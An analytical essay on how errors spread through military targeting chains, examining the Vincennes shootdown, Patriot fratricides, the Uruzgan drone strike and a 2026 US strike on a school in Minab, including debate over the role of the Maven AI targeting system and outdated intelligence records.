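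The captain may also leave out the system's testing record, which is the kind of information the cadets used best. They followed an adviser more readily when they knew it had been tested extensively. A commander who hears only "we think it's rockets" doesn't know that a system produced the conclusion, let alone how well that system has performed on warehouses. He is more likely to judge the claim by what he knows of the captain, who may have an excellent record from years when she examined the pictures herself.

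Rosen and Anderson-Samways imagine a case in which an analyst picks a target from an AI-generated list and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the system proposes a bomb with a larger blast and updates its estimate of civilian harm. An officer, a military lawyer and the commander then weigh the risk of losing the target against the risk to civilians. All three may think carefully, but they are relying on the same estimate, which none of them has necessarily checked. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend that people review each AI-generated target at every stage, which would help only if at least one reviewer went back to the evidence.

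Kahn and colleagues suggest laboratory experiments with teams to study what happens when military procedures call for too much trust in an algorithm. A similar experiment could test the captain's role. Researchers could give commanders the same wrong assessment in four ways: directly from the system, from an officer who says it came from the system, from an officer who doesn't mention the system, and from an officer who wrote down her own view of the pictures before reading the system's assessment. They would also need to include correct assessments, because otherwise a commander who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

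## Deference in military crews: Vincennes, Patriot and Uruzgan

On 3 July 1988, an officer aboard the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser in the Persian Gulf, gave his captain a false figure that he could have checked on the console in front of him. The ship's equipment had the correct figure, but the ship then shot down an Iranian airliner with some 290 people on board. In 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot missile batteries trusted equipment that was wrong. In 2010, in a case in the Afghan province of Uruzgan that involved no AI, a warning about children became weaker as people passed it along.

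### The airliner that was climbing

The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that connects a ship's radar to its computers, displays and missiles. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. The airliner flew towards the ship for about seven minutes before two missiles hit the plane. The main source is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). For it, Rear Admiral William Fogarty's team compared the crew's testimony with Aegis's data tapes, which contradict it. The tapes are better evidence than the report's views on blame, which deserve some caution because the department was judging its own people.

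The crew first misidentified the aircraft. A ship can send an aircraft a radio query, and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner answered throughout in Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use. About three minutes into the flight, the sailor in charge of identification reported a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had set his query to the airliner's distance as it left the airport, and he left the setting there for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The Mode II reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never attached a Mode II code to the airliner's track, but the sailor was using a separate readout that did not follow the track automatically. He announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice circuit, and a colleague labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen that the captain and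 his senior officers were watching.

In the last minute or so, the sailor who relayed information about air contacts began to report that the aircraft was descending, although the tapes show it climbing steadily. He called this out at every gap on the circuit, and by the end he was shouting.

| Distance from the ship | Altitude on the tapes | Altitude that operators later recalled |
|---|---|---|
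| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (one man), 7,700 feet (another) |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 10,000 feet (one man), 7,800 feet (another) |

Several men remembered a figure of 7,800 feet. Fogarty's team traced one of these memories to a real reading, which Aegis had taken 33 seconds after the missile struck, while the wreck was falling.

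Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor was convinced he was watching an F-14 attack and had unconsciously distorted what he saw to fit that belief. Fogarty also suggested that the sailor may have confused range and altitude on his readout, or may have called out only the shrinking range, which others took for altitude. Three other men supported the report of a descent, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently, since many of the crew were listening to the same circuit.

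The captain's main adviser on air defence could have stopped the error by glancing at his console, but he passed the report on as fact. He testified that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. He was also the ship's radio link to the force commander, which left him less time to look. A second air-defence officer should have provided another check, but the captain had moved his best man from that post to sit beside him and gave the post to someone who had not finished qualifying for it. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, concluded that this had removed a double check.

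Two other warnings had no effect. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else challenged the F-14 label. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two men judged the aircraft to be a regular civilian flight. They recalled telling their tactical action officer, who did not recall hearing it. The captain of the Sides decided that the aircraft was no threat and turned his attention to another one. The public version of the timeline, from which officials removed many entries, includes no message passing either judgment to the Vincennes.

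Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, although Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified this one as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected the output. Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types. It did record a climb and a transponder code, from which a person might have worked out that the F-14 label was doubtful. The air-defence adviser never looked at that record, so he cannot have rejected it. The Vincennes case is therefore better evidence of deference to colleagues than of algorithm aversion, although the result was the same as if the crew had distrusted a correct machine.

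The senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone, and Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that the altitude was decisive, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship and not answering warnings, and an attacker could still have struck from 13,000 feet. All three thought the captain had acted reasonably given what he was told, and the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the Pentagon cleared him.

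The crew's version also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had first said the plane was diving and was outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was climbing and was inside the corridor.

### What the Navy learned about teams

Fogarty recommended a study of how stress affects people who work with systems such as Aegis. The Navy's main response was a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS, which ran through most of the 1990s. Researchers sat naval teams at simulated combat consoles, presented them with ambiguous aircraft, and varied the workload, the displays and the training.

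Some of the experiments dealt with how teams talk. When there is little to do, people can ask each other questions. When there is a lot, asking uses up time, and a team does better if its members send what others need before anyone requests it. Researchers measured this with a ratio:

anticipation ratio = messages that give information ÷ messages that ask for it

A team whose members send 12 reports and make six requests has a ratio of reports to requests of 2, which rises to 4 if they need to make only three requests. Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty trained teams of naval officers to notice when a colleague was overloaded and to send information unasked, and they had some leaders give short, regular summaries of the situation. The trained teams performed better than untrained ones in later scenarios, and their communication changed as intended.

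But the sailor who reported the descent would have done well on this measure, since he kept sending information without being asked. A high ratio helps only if the information is right or somebody corrects it. TADMUS researchers also studied mutual backup, which means noticing and correcting a colleague's mistake, or taking over work that a colleague can't manage. They developed a debriefing method called team dimensional training, which the Navy adopted. After an exercise, an instructor leads the crew through how they exchanged information, how clearly they spoke, how they backed each other up, and how they led. The crew have to supply the examples themselves, and they can find mistakes, such as failing to check the altitude, even if they destroyed the right target.

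The programme also produced an experimental display that plotted an aircraft's past movements and listed the evidence for and against it being a threat. Experienced officers who used it in simulations asked fewer clarifying questions and took more defensive action against imminent threats. These results come from simulators, and accidents like the one in 1988 are too rare for anyone to tell whether the training has prevented any.

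### Patriot crews and the automatic mode

Little of this seems to have reached the Army's air defence branch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, reviewed some 20 years of the Army's human-factors assessments of the system. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that none of them mentioned the Vincennes.

According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot battery uses radar and computers to detect and classify aircraft and missiles, and shows operators the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

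During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of those missiles did any damage. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called this a substantial success. Patriots also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the batteries shot down roughly one flight in 20,000. But because there were so few enemy missiles, these two mistakes made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US units.

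The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) makes it possible to follow the error through several steps:

1. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches, and the crew did not know that anything was wrong.
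2. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria were very broad, because programmers had based them on missiles from all over the world and not on those Iraq was known to have.
3. The battery had not loaded the codes for one of the two identification modes that could have shown the aircraft was friendly. It queried the Tornado in the other and got no reply.
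4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
5. The screen showed a missile coming straight at them, and they fired.

British investigators thought the crew had about a minute to decide. Hawley says they had less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different things. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and if the symbol had been right, waiting could have killed them. They followed the rules, and *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found no negligence.

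The other shooting followed an attempt to add a human check. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), after the loss of the Tornado, units kept their launchers on standby so that somebody could double-check before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. He did not know, or in the rush did not remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. There was no ballistic missile for the interceptor to hit, and its seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The officer had deferred to the system's report of an incoming missile, but he had not knowingly approved a shot.

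Hawley traces these failures to decisions that began decades earlier. An engineer told him that the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting missiles in a nuclear war, when few friendly aircraft would be nearby. The Army's first guidance was not to use that mode, but Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War persuaded the Army to rely on it. Operators had less and less to do except watch, so the Army gave them less training and used less experienced crews. Tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training did not cover this. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army conceded that 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the air.

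The crews still had the formal power to refuse, but they lacked time, competence and access to the evidence. Official policy had required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly 20 years, and Hawley says that people treated the requirement as met if "a warm body" was at the console. He had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he has some interest in showing that he was right. But the Defense Science Board also found that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust its software, and it recommended giving operators more control.

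More human control also has drawbacks. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles can arrive too fast for a person to manage each step of an interception, and that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed in a mass attack. After the second shooting, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, stopped them from firing without its specific permission. In Hawley's view, this took Patriot out of the fight and did no harm only because, by luck, no more missiles came. Training improved afterwards, and the Army taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in a 2006 test of new software, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft in ways that resembled the errors of 2003.

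### Children on the video in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team was operating with Afghan troops near the village of Khod when a Predator drone began following a group of vehicles some miles away. The drone's crew was at an Air Force base in Nevada. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed descriptions of what they saw. The crew spoke by radio to an air controller with the troops, who passed the information to the ground commander.

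The commander could not order an attack until he had positive identification (PID), meaning reasonable certainty that the people in the vehicles were a lawful target. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, a reconstruction from the investigation file, quotes the controller telling an aircrew, "We really need PID". Intercepted messages described insurgents gathering to attack, which gave real grounds for suspicion.

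The US military later released a transcript of the crew's conversation, in which the description of the children changes at almost every step. The screeners reported one child near a vehicle, then two. The crew doubted it, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quick to call out children but not rifles. The crew told the controller that there were two "possible" children. He asked whether that meant toddlers or teenagers, and they settled on adolescents, aged about 12. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. Every change made an attack easier to justify, though none was a plain lie, since a blurred figure on a night-time video may well be a teenager. The pilot had said earlier in the flight that he hoped they could make out a rifle, so he was poorly placed to weigh a report of children fairly.

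Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US investigation, found that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" information that the convoy was not an attacking force, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) reports that the ground commander came to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents. Helicopters attacked, then stopped when their crews saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested women were present. The strike killed up to 23 people and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010).

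The screeners had seen the children but did not speak to the commander directly. The drone crew could have passed on the screeners' words unchanged, and the controller could have asked how sure they were. McHale also blamed the command posts above the ground commander for failing to give him evidence and analysis that the vehicles were not a threat. Those posts were far from the fighting and had hours to look.

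### What a shared record would have fixed

In all these cases, information changed between one step and the next, long before anyone used language models in targeting. One hope is that software could now prevent this by showing everyone the same record.

| Incident | What a shared record could have corrected | What it would have left |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The report of a descent, if the large screen had shown altitude | Whether a climbing aircraft that ignored warnings was hostile |
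| Tornado | The battery's isolation, if other units' tracks and the missing codes had reached it | The faulty transponder and the overly broad missile criteria |
| F/A-18 | The officer's mistake about the launchers, if his screen had clearly shown that the batteries were in automatic mode | The false missile track |
| Uruzgan | The change from "children" to "adolescents", if the commander had read the screeners' own words | Whether to attack a convoy with children in it |

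Fogarty and Crowe both wanted the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screens. British investigators thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the Patriot crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. Both improvements are fairly cheap and address errors that contributed to deaths.

But the large screen on the Vincennes was already a shared record of a kind, and it helped spread the mistake. Once a sailor had typed "F-14" beside the track, everyone who looked up saw the label. They could not see from it that the identification was based on a momentary reading from a separate device, which nobody had managed to repeat. If the Patriot battery had shared its conclusion about the Tornado, other units would have seen an enemy missile too. As with the one-line summary of the warehouse, people needed to see the evidence behind the conclusion. A program that summarised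 the screeners' messages for a commander would also have to show their original words, because it could change "child" to "adolescent" as easily as the drone crew did.

People also need time to read the record. The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes to decide after he learned of the aircraft, and he spent most of that time on the gunboats. In Uruzgan, people had both the time and the video but still did not act on it. Even after the attack, the special operations headquarters at first refused to report that civilians had probably died, although the drone's video showed women and children at the scene, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*.

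## The Minab school strike, step by step

In Uruzgan, a warning about children became weaker as several people relayed it over a few hours. The warning about the school in Minab was about seven years old when US missiles hit the building on 28 February 2026, and the officers who prepared the strike had apparently never seen that warning.

The public knows the cause mainly from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its findings. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, and that formal investigators would interview everyone from the planners to the people who carried out the strike. By July, the investigators had finished much of their work, and Central Command, which commissioned the investigation, was reviewing the result, according to AP News (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from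 probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes the pressure from Congress that month. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the Pentagon had also delayed a standard intelligence review.

In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the findings would stay secret until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that the report had been nearly finished for months. On 26 November, O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) said the Pentagon had still not released it. After the 2021 drone strike in Kabul, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

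### The morning of the strike

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to AP News' reconstruction, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab decided to send the children home. They phoned parents, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Airwars (2026) collected testimony that the first missile hit the school between 11:16 and 11:20, and a second hit less than a minute later. Many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike.

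Iranian officials at first gave death tolls of up to 175. In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission also counted 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The best figure is therefore about 157, although Airwars allows for as many as 168. Iran kept using 168, and its footballers arrived at the World Cup with "#168" pins on their jackets. The school, which news reports often call a girls' school, taught boys and girls on separate floors, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead pupils.

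There is little doubt that the United States carried out the strike. Iran's Mehr news agency published a video, which reporters verified, of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school, and only the United States is known to have used Tomahawks in this war. President Trump first blamed Iran, and in late June he still said, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Cooper, however, testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*.

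The missiles probably went where officers had aimed them. Reuters found that the school and at least six buildings in the adjoining compound were the only places struck within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, The Business Standard). A stray missile would be unlikely to produce that pattern. Whoever matched the weapon to the target and fired it seems to have done so correctly, and the mistake was in identifying the building.

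The strike on the school may not have been the only such mistake in the compound. Airwars records that the missiles also hit a pharmacy next to the school, and the dead technician worked at the clinic there. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that new walls had separated the clinic from the surrounding buildings in 2022. Officials have talked to reporters mainly about the school, so it is unclear whether the clinic was itself a target or stood too close to one.

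### How the school kept its military label

The school building used to belong to a base of the Revolutionary Guards' navy. People briefed on the preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had sent Central Command data in which a code marked the building as a military target. They said officers at Central Command then used this outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. This explanation has the widest support. Several news organisations have reported it, but all of them rely on unnamed officials and may have spoken to some of the same ones.

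The evidence that the building's use changed is much firmer, because anyone with satellite pictures can check it. The New York Times found that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. It also found that nearby watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. The Washington Post dated the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found the play area in Google Earth images from as early as 2017. The school also had a website with years of photographs of its pupils.

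Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, calls the changes in the imagery subtle. A new wall might be, but a sports field and three public entrances are easier to notice, at least for someone comparing new and old images. Albergotti adds that reviewers who did not make this comparison would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. That is probably closer to what happened.

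How old were the pictures that the staff used? Seven years, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If so, they dated from about 2019, when the fence had stood for at least three years and the play area for about two. The age of the pictures can't then explain the error by itself, because even the old ones should have shown a school. Either nobody looked closely, or somebody looked and saw the naval building that the label had led them to expect. Staff should also have rechecked pictures that old at least once under the Joint Chiefs' five-year rule. (The figure might be a mix-up with an analyst's note from the same year.)

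The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the information never reached commanders. A US official told AP News that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, and that the information had not spread widely enough among the agencies and staffs involved. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, but they agree on the main point, and the second newsroom's confirmation makes the analyst's note more credible than most of what officials have leaked.

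The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to it. The DIA runs MIDB and has been building an automated replacement called MARS, but the switch is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies. The problem extends beyond Iran, as US target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

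Someone had to manually copy the analyst's finding that the site was now a school from one computer system to another, and it is unclear whose job that was. On one of the ship's bridges Hutchins studied, the person keeping the chart would have heard the analyst say it and corrected the chart. MARS would remove the copying step only if it also takes in what analysts write in tools like the one used in 2019, because a faster database without those notes would still have delivered the wrong label.

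The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times and nobody updated the database. This rests on one newspaper's investigation, and it would help a great deal to know who did the reviews and what they looked at. A reviewer who only checked that the coordinates matched the building would have passed the school every time. So would one who compared the file with MIDB, because the database itself was out of date.

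The DIA's priorities may be part of the explanation. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and Iran's navy had ranked lower. When the war made the navy a main target, staff may have drawn on records that analysts had neglected for years.

Something similar happened long before Maven. In 1999 the CIA, using old maps and poor methods, mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and the resulting air strike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Belgrade shows that an outdated record and planners who assume it has been checked are enough to cause such a strike without AI, though AI may still have made a difference at Minab.

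### Vetting, staff cuts and the first day

Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable, but that is an opinion about what commanders should do. Since the file seems to have contained no sign of a school, a commander following the 2018 doctrine could have skipped vetting without feeling careless.

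Vetting might also have failed. The DIA would have compared the file with its own records, which listed a naval facility, and could have voted to concur in good faith. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency had a better chance of catching the error, because its analysts work from imagery. The New York Times reports that officers are supposed to use that agency's imagery to update older DIA data, and that investigators were also examining the agency's work. The agency that held the 2019 note could also have found it, if it had searched the right tool.

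An up-to-date no-strike list would have provided another chance to spare the school. In late 2022, Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Wes Bryant, who led the office's assessments of civilian harm, told AP News that its staff had worked on updating no-strike lists, but that this work stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's size. A former Pentagon official, speaking anonymously, called the bombing a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

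The cuts are well documented, but nobody can show that they caused the error at Minab. Bryant said that people at the Pentagon knew the list was out of date while he worked there, so the school had been open for years without anyone protecting it. With a full staff, the office might have reached Minab by February 2026, or it might have been busy with another country. The cuts removed one of the few groups whose work began with civilian buildings instead of targets, which made such an error more likely to go uncorrected.

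The pace of the strikes is probably not enough to explain the error. The first day's roughly 1,000 strikes came about 86 seconds apart on average, and the New York Times' sources said officers sometimes fail to verify information in the opening days of a war. But former military leaders told Albergotti that the Minab compound would have been a deliberate target, likely from a list that the United States had compiled over decades. The compound had been mislabeled for about ten years. A slower first day would have saved the school only if somebody had used the extra time to look at new pictures.

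Albergotti's sources said human reviewers would normally check such a target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, though the sources did not know exactly what happened in this case. If the reviewers had to get through a thousand files in those two days, the pace could have affected their review. Even if only one in a thousand of the war's 13,000 target files had been as wrong as this one, there would have been 13 such strikes.

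Commanders wanted a large first wave partly because surprise is valuable and targets may move or hide once the bombing starts, but a building on a known base can't move. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper was telling the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted the target list. In hindsight, commanders would have had time to hold back files with old pictures for another day.

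### Blaming people or blaming software

The accounts of AI's part in the strike seem to contradict each other.

| Date in 2026 | Reported in | AI's part in the strike | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | The New York Times | New technology was unlikely to be the cause | Unnamed officials, early in the investigation |
| 18 March | Albergotti | People missed the school, and AI probably would not have | Former officers and people familiar with parts of the campaign |
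| 22 September | The Yeshiva World | Maven does not independently select targets, and commanders decide | Pentagon officials |
| 23 October | EconoTimes | Maven recommended the site | An earlier Bloomberg report |
| 23 October | EconoTimes | AI helped with targeting, but a human made the final decision | The belief of David Petraeus, a retired general |
| 26 November | O'Connor | Over-reliance on AI contributed, along with outdated intelligence and ignored warnings | Media reports citing US officials |

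The two March accounts appeared within three weeks of the strike, when investigators expected to need months. The later accounts draw on more investigation, but they are second-hand and rely on anonymous officials. The sources in either group may have had an interest in where the blame fell. Blaming people in March protected a programme the Pentagon was proud of, while the later focus on over-reliance could take some pressure off the people who kept the records.

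Much of the disagreement would disappear if outsiders knew how the building got onto the strike list. An officer may have taken it straight from the old target list, and Maven may only have displayed it and helped match a weapon to it. AI would then have had little to do with the error. Or Maven may have ranked and recommended the building from the old record, and the staff may have assumed that a system with so many sources had already checked the record against recent images. "Human error" and "over-reliance on AI" would then describe the same event. A third possibility is that computer vision classified the school as a military building, but this seems least likely because the DIA's label already explains the mistake.

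The Pentagon's statement that Maven doesn't select targets can be true even if Maven recommended the site, because an officer had to accept the recommendation. Petraeus's belief is plausible for the same reason, but it is weak evidence that the officer had any way of knowing the recommendation was wrong.

The Decoder repeats a claim that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. This is hard to reconcile with The New York Times' account, in which Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. The figure is also suspiciously close to the number of targets US forces struck that day, so reports may have mistaken targets struck with Maven's help for targets that Claude proposed.

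Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this error, because software can take in far more information than people can, and even an internet search would have found the school. He is likely right that software given the right task would have done better. But by his own account, a computer-vision comparison of old and new pictures normally came only after a human reviewer had noticed an anomaly and flagged the target. The software could therefore have helped only if someone was already suspicious, and optional vetting has the same problem. Nobody has established whether anyone requested the comparison.

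Although the government wrote the records, a company that supplies targeting software helps decide what the screen shows, including whether an officer can see the age of a record, and whether an old date stops a file from going forward. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them". In his experience, such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing tasks can speed up that kind of error.

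### What changed in Maven afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system. According to The Yeshiva World, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity and tightened the procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

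These changes address the right problem. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want targets compared automatically with services such as Google Maps, with any mismatch sent to a person. At Minab, such a check could have been independent in the sense used earlier, because the people who painted the walls and posted photographs of the pupils had no connection with the DIA, so their evidence did not repeat its mistake. Reassessment by Maven would help much less if it mainly involved rereading military databases.

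Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building in another Iranian town as a probable school, and an analyst agrees and drops the target, the DIA's record will still list a barracks. A planner who takes the target from that record a year later, perhaps with different software, will get the old label again unless somebody has corrected it. The analyst's finding, like the 2019 note, would be in a tool that the next person does not read.

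A person should probably approve each correction to the records, rather than Maven making it alone. Maven could mistake a real rocket store for a school, and an enemy who understood the system could paint a playground on a barracks roof. An error in the central database would also spread to everyone who uses it, much as the "F-14" label did on the Vincennes. But someone has to be responsible for deciding on each correction by a deadline, and officers should not be able to strike the building until that person has decided. The published descriptions of the changes mention neither rule.

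The flags may also make reviewers less careful. Suppose that ten of 1,000 planned targets are mislabelled, and that the new tool flags seven of them along with 5 percent of the correct ones. Reviewers get about 57 flags, of which 50 are false alarms, so they may start to dismiss flags quickly. They may also come to rely on the tool to catch errors, although three of the 943 files without a flag are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of errors would miss two of the ten with no tool at all. If they investigate every flag properly but approve every other file without checking it, they miss three.

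So the same software could be an independent check in one headquarters and one more thing to defer to in another, depending on the data it uses and what reviewers do when it flags nothing. A useful test would run the new version on the records as they stood on 27 February and record whether it flags the school, how many other sites it flags, and how many of those flags are right. The designers knew about Minab when they made the changes, so the test would also need old mistakes they had not studied. Central Command could then compare reviewers who use the tool with reviewers who don't. The accounts of the upgrade include no such results, and The Yeshiva World reports that some defence officials and outside experts still expect outdated intelligence to cause deadly errors.

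### The four conditions at Minab

Of the four conditions for judgment, access to the evidence failed most clearly. The official who spoke to AP News said the people developing targets did not know the building was a school. The evidence was in a tool they did not use and on websites they apparently did not check. A collateral damage estimate may not have helped, because a staff that mistook the school for a naval building would probably have looked for civilians around it, not inside. Nobody has disclosed whether the file showed the date of the latest picture. If it did, the approving commander had at least one reason to ask questions.

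Time is harder to assess because the Pentagon has not disclosed how long anyone spent on this file. The United States had about ten years to correct the label, but the last reviewers may have had minutes. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targeting packages, though he was speaking generally.

The evidence on competence comes mostly from Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven. He told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He also saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. A shortage of trained staff makes software more attractive but leaves fewer people who can tell when the software's output repeats an old mistake. Staff also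 need to understand what the software does. An officer who wrongly believed that Maven checked for outdated records would have had a plausible excuse for not checking.

No public account suggests that anyone lacked the authority to refuse. Military experts told Albergotti that officers would have removed the target from the list if they had identified it as a school. The "ignored warnings" that O'Connor mentions could show otherwise. If officials mean that someone raised the school shortly before the strike and superiors went ahead anyway, that person had no real power to refuse. If they mean only the note from 2019, the commander could have refused the strike but had no reason to.

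## Who answers for a decision made in many steps

An officer who approved the Minab strike may not deserve much blame if the file showed no sign of a school. But about 157 people died, and several other people had chances over ten years to correct the record. Separating four meanings of "responsible" helps in deciding who should answer for a strike like this.

### Cause, blame, liability and accountability

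Suppose the force protecting the port bombs the warehouse, which turns out to hold only furniture, and the night watchman dies. The pilot and the analyst who nominated the building both caused his death. But causing a death is weak evidence of blame, because a pilot who had good reason to trust a properly approved order may have done nothing wrong.

Someone is *to blame* if they did wrong, on purpose or through carelessness, and have no good excuse. An analyst who saw a furniture company's sign in the pictures and left it out of the file would be to blame, even though he never touched a weapon. Someone is *legally liable* if the law lets a court or another authority punish them or make them pay. A person or body is *accountable* if they must explain a decision and bear consequences for it. A commander may have to explain the strike to investigators, and may lose her post, even if she made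 no mistake herself.

After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the Pentagon published its investigation and cleared the captain. Relatives of the passengers sued the US government and companies that had built the Aegis system, but in 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the case because US law bars claims that arise from combat. Four years later the United States agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability, and no court decided whether anyone was at fault.

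### Too little blame, or blame for the wrong person

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the result. Minab is a good example, because different people kept the old record, noticed the change and set the coordinates.

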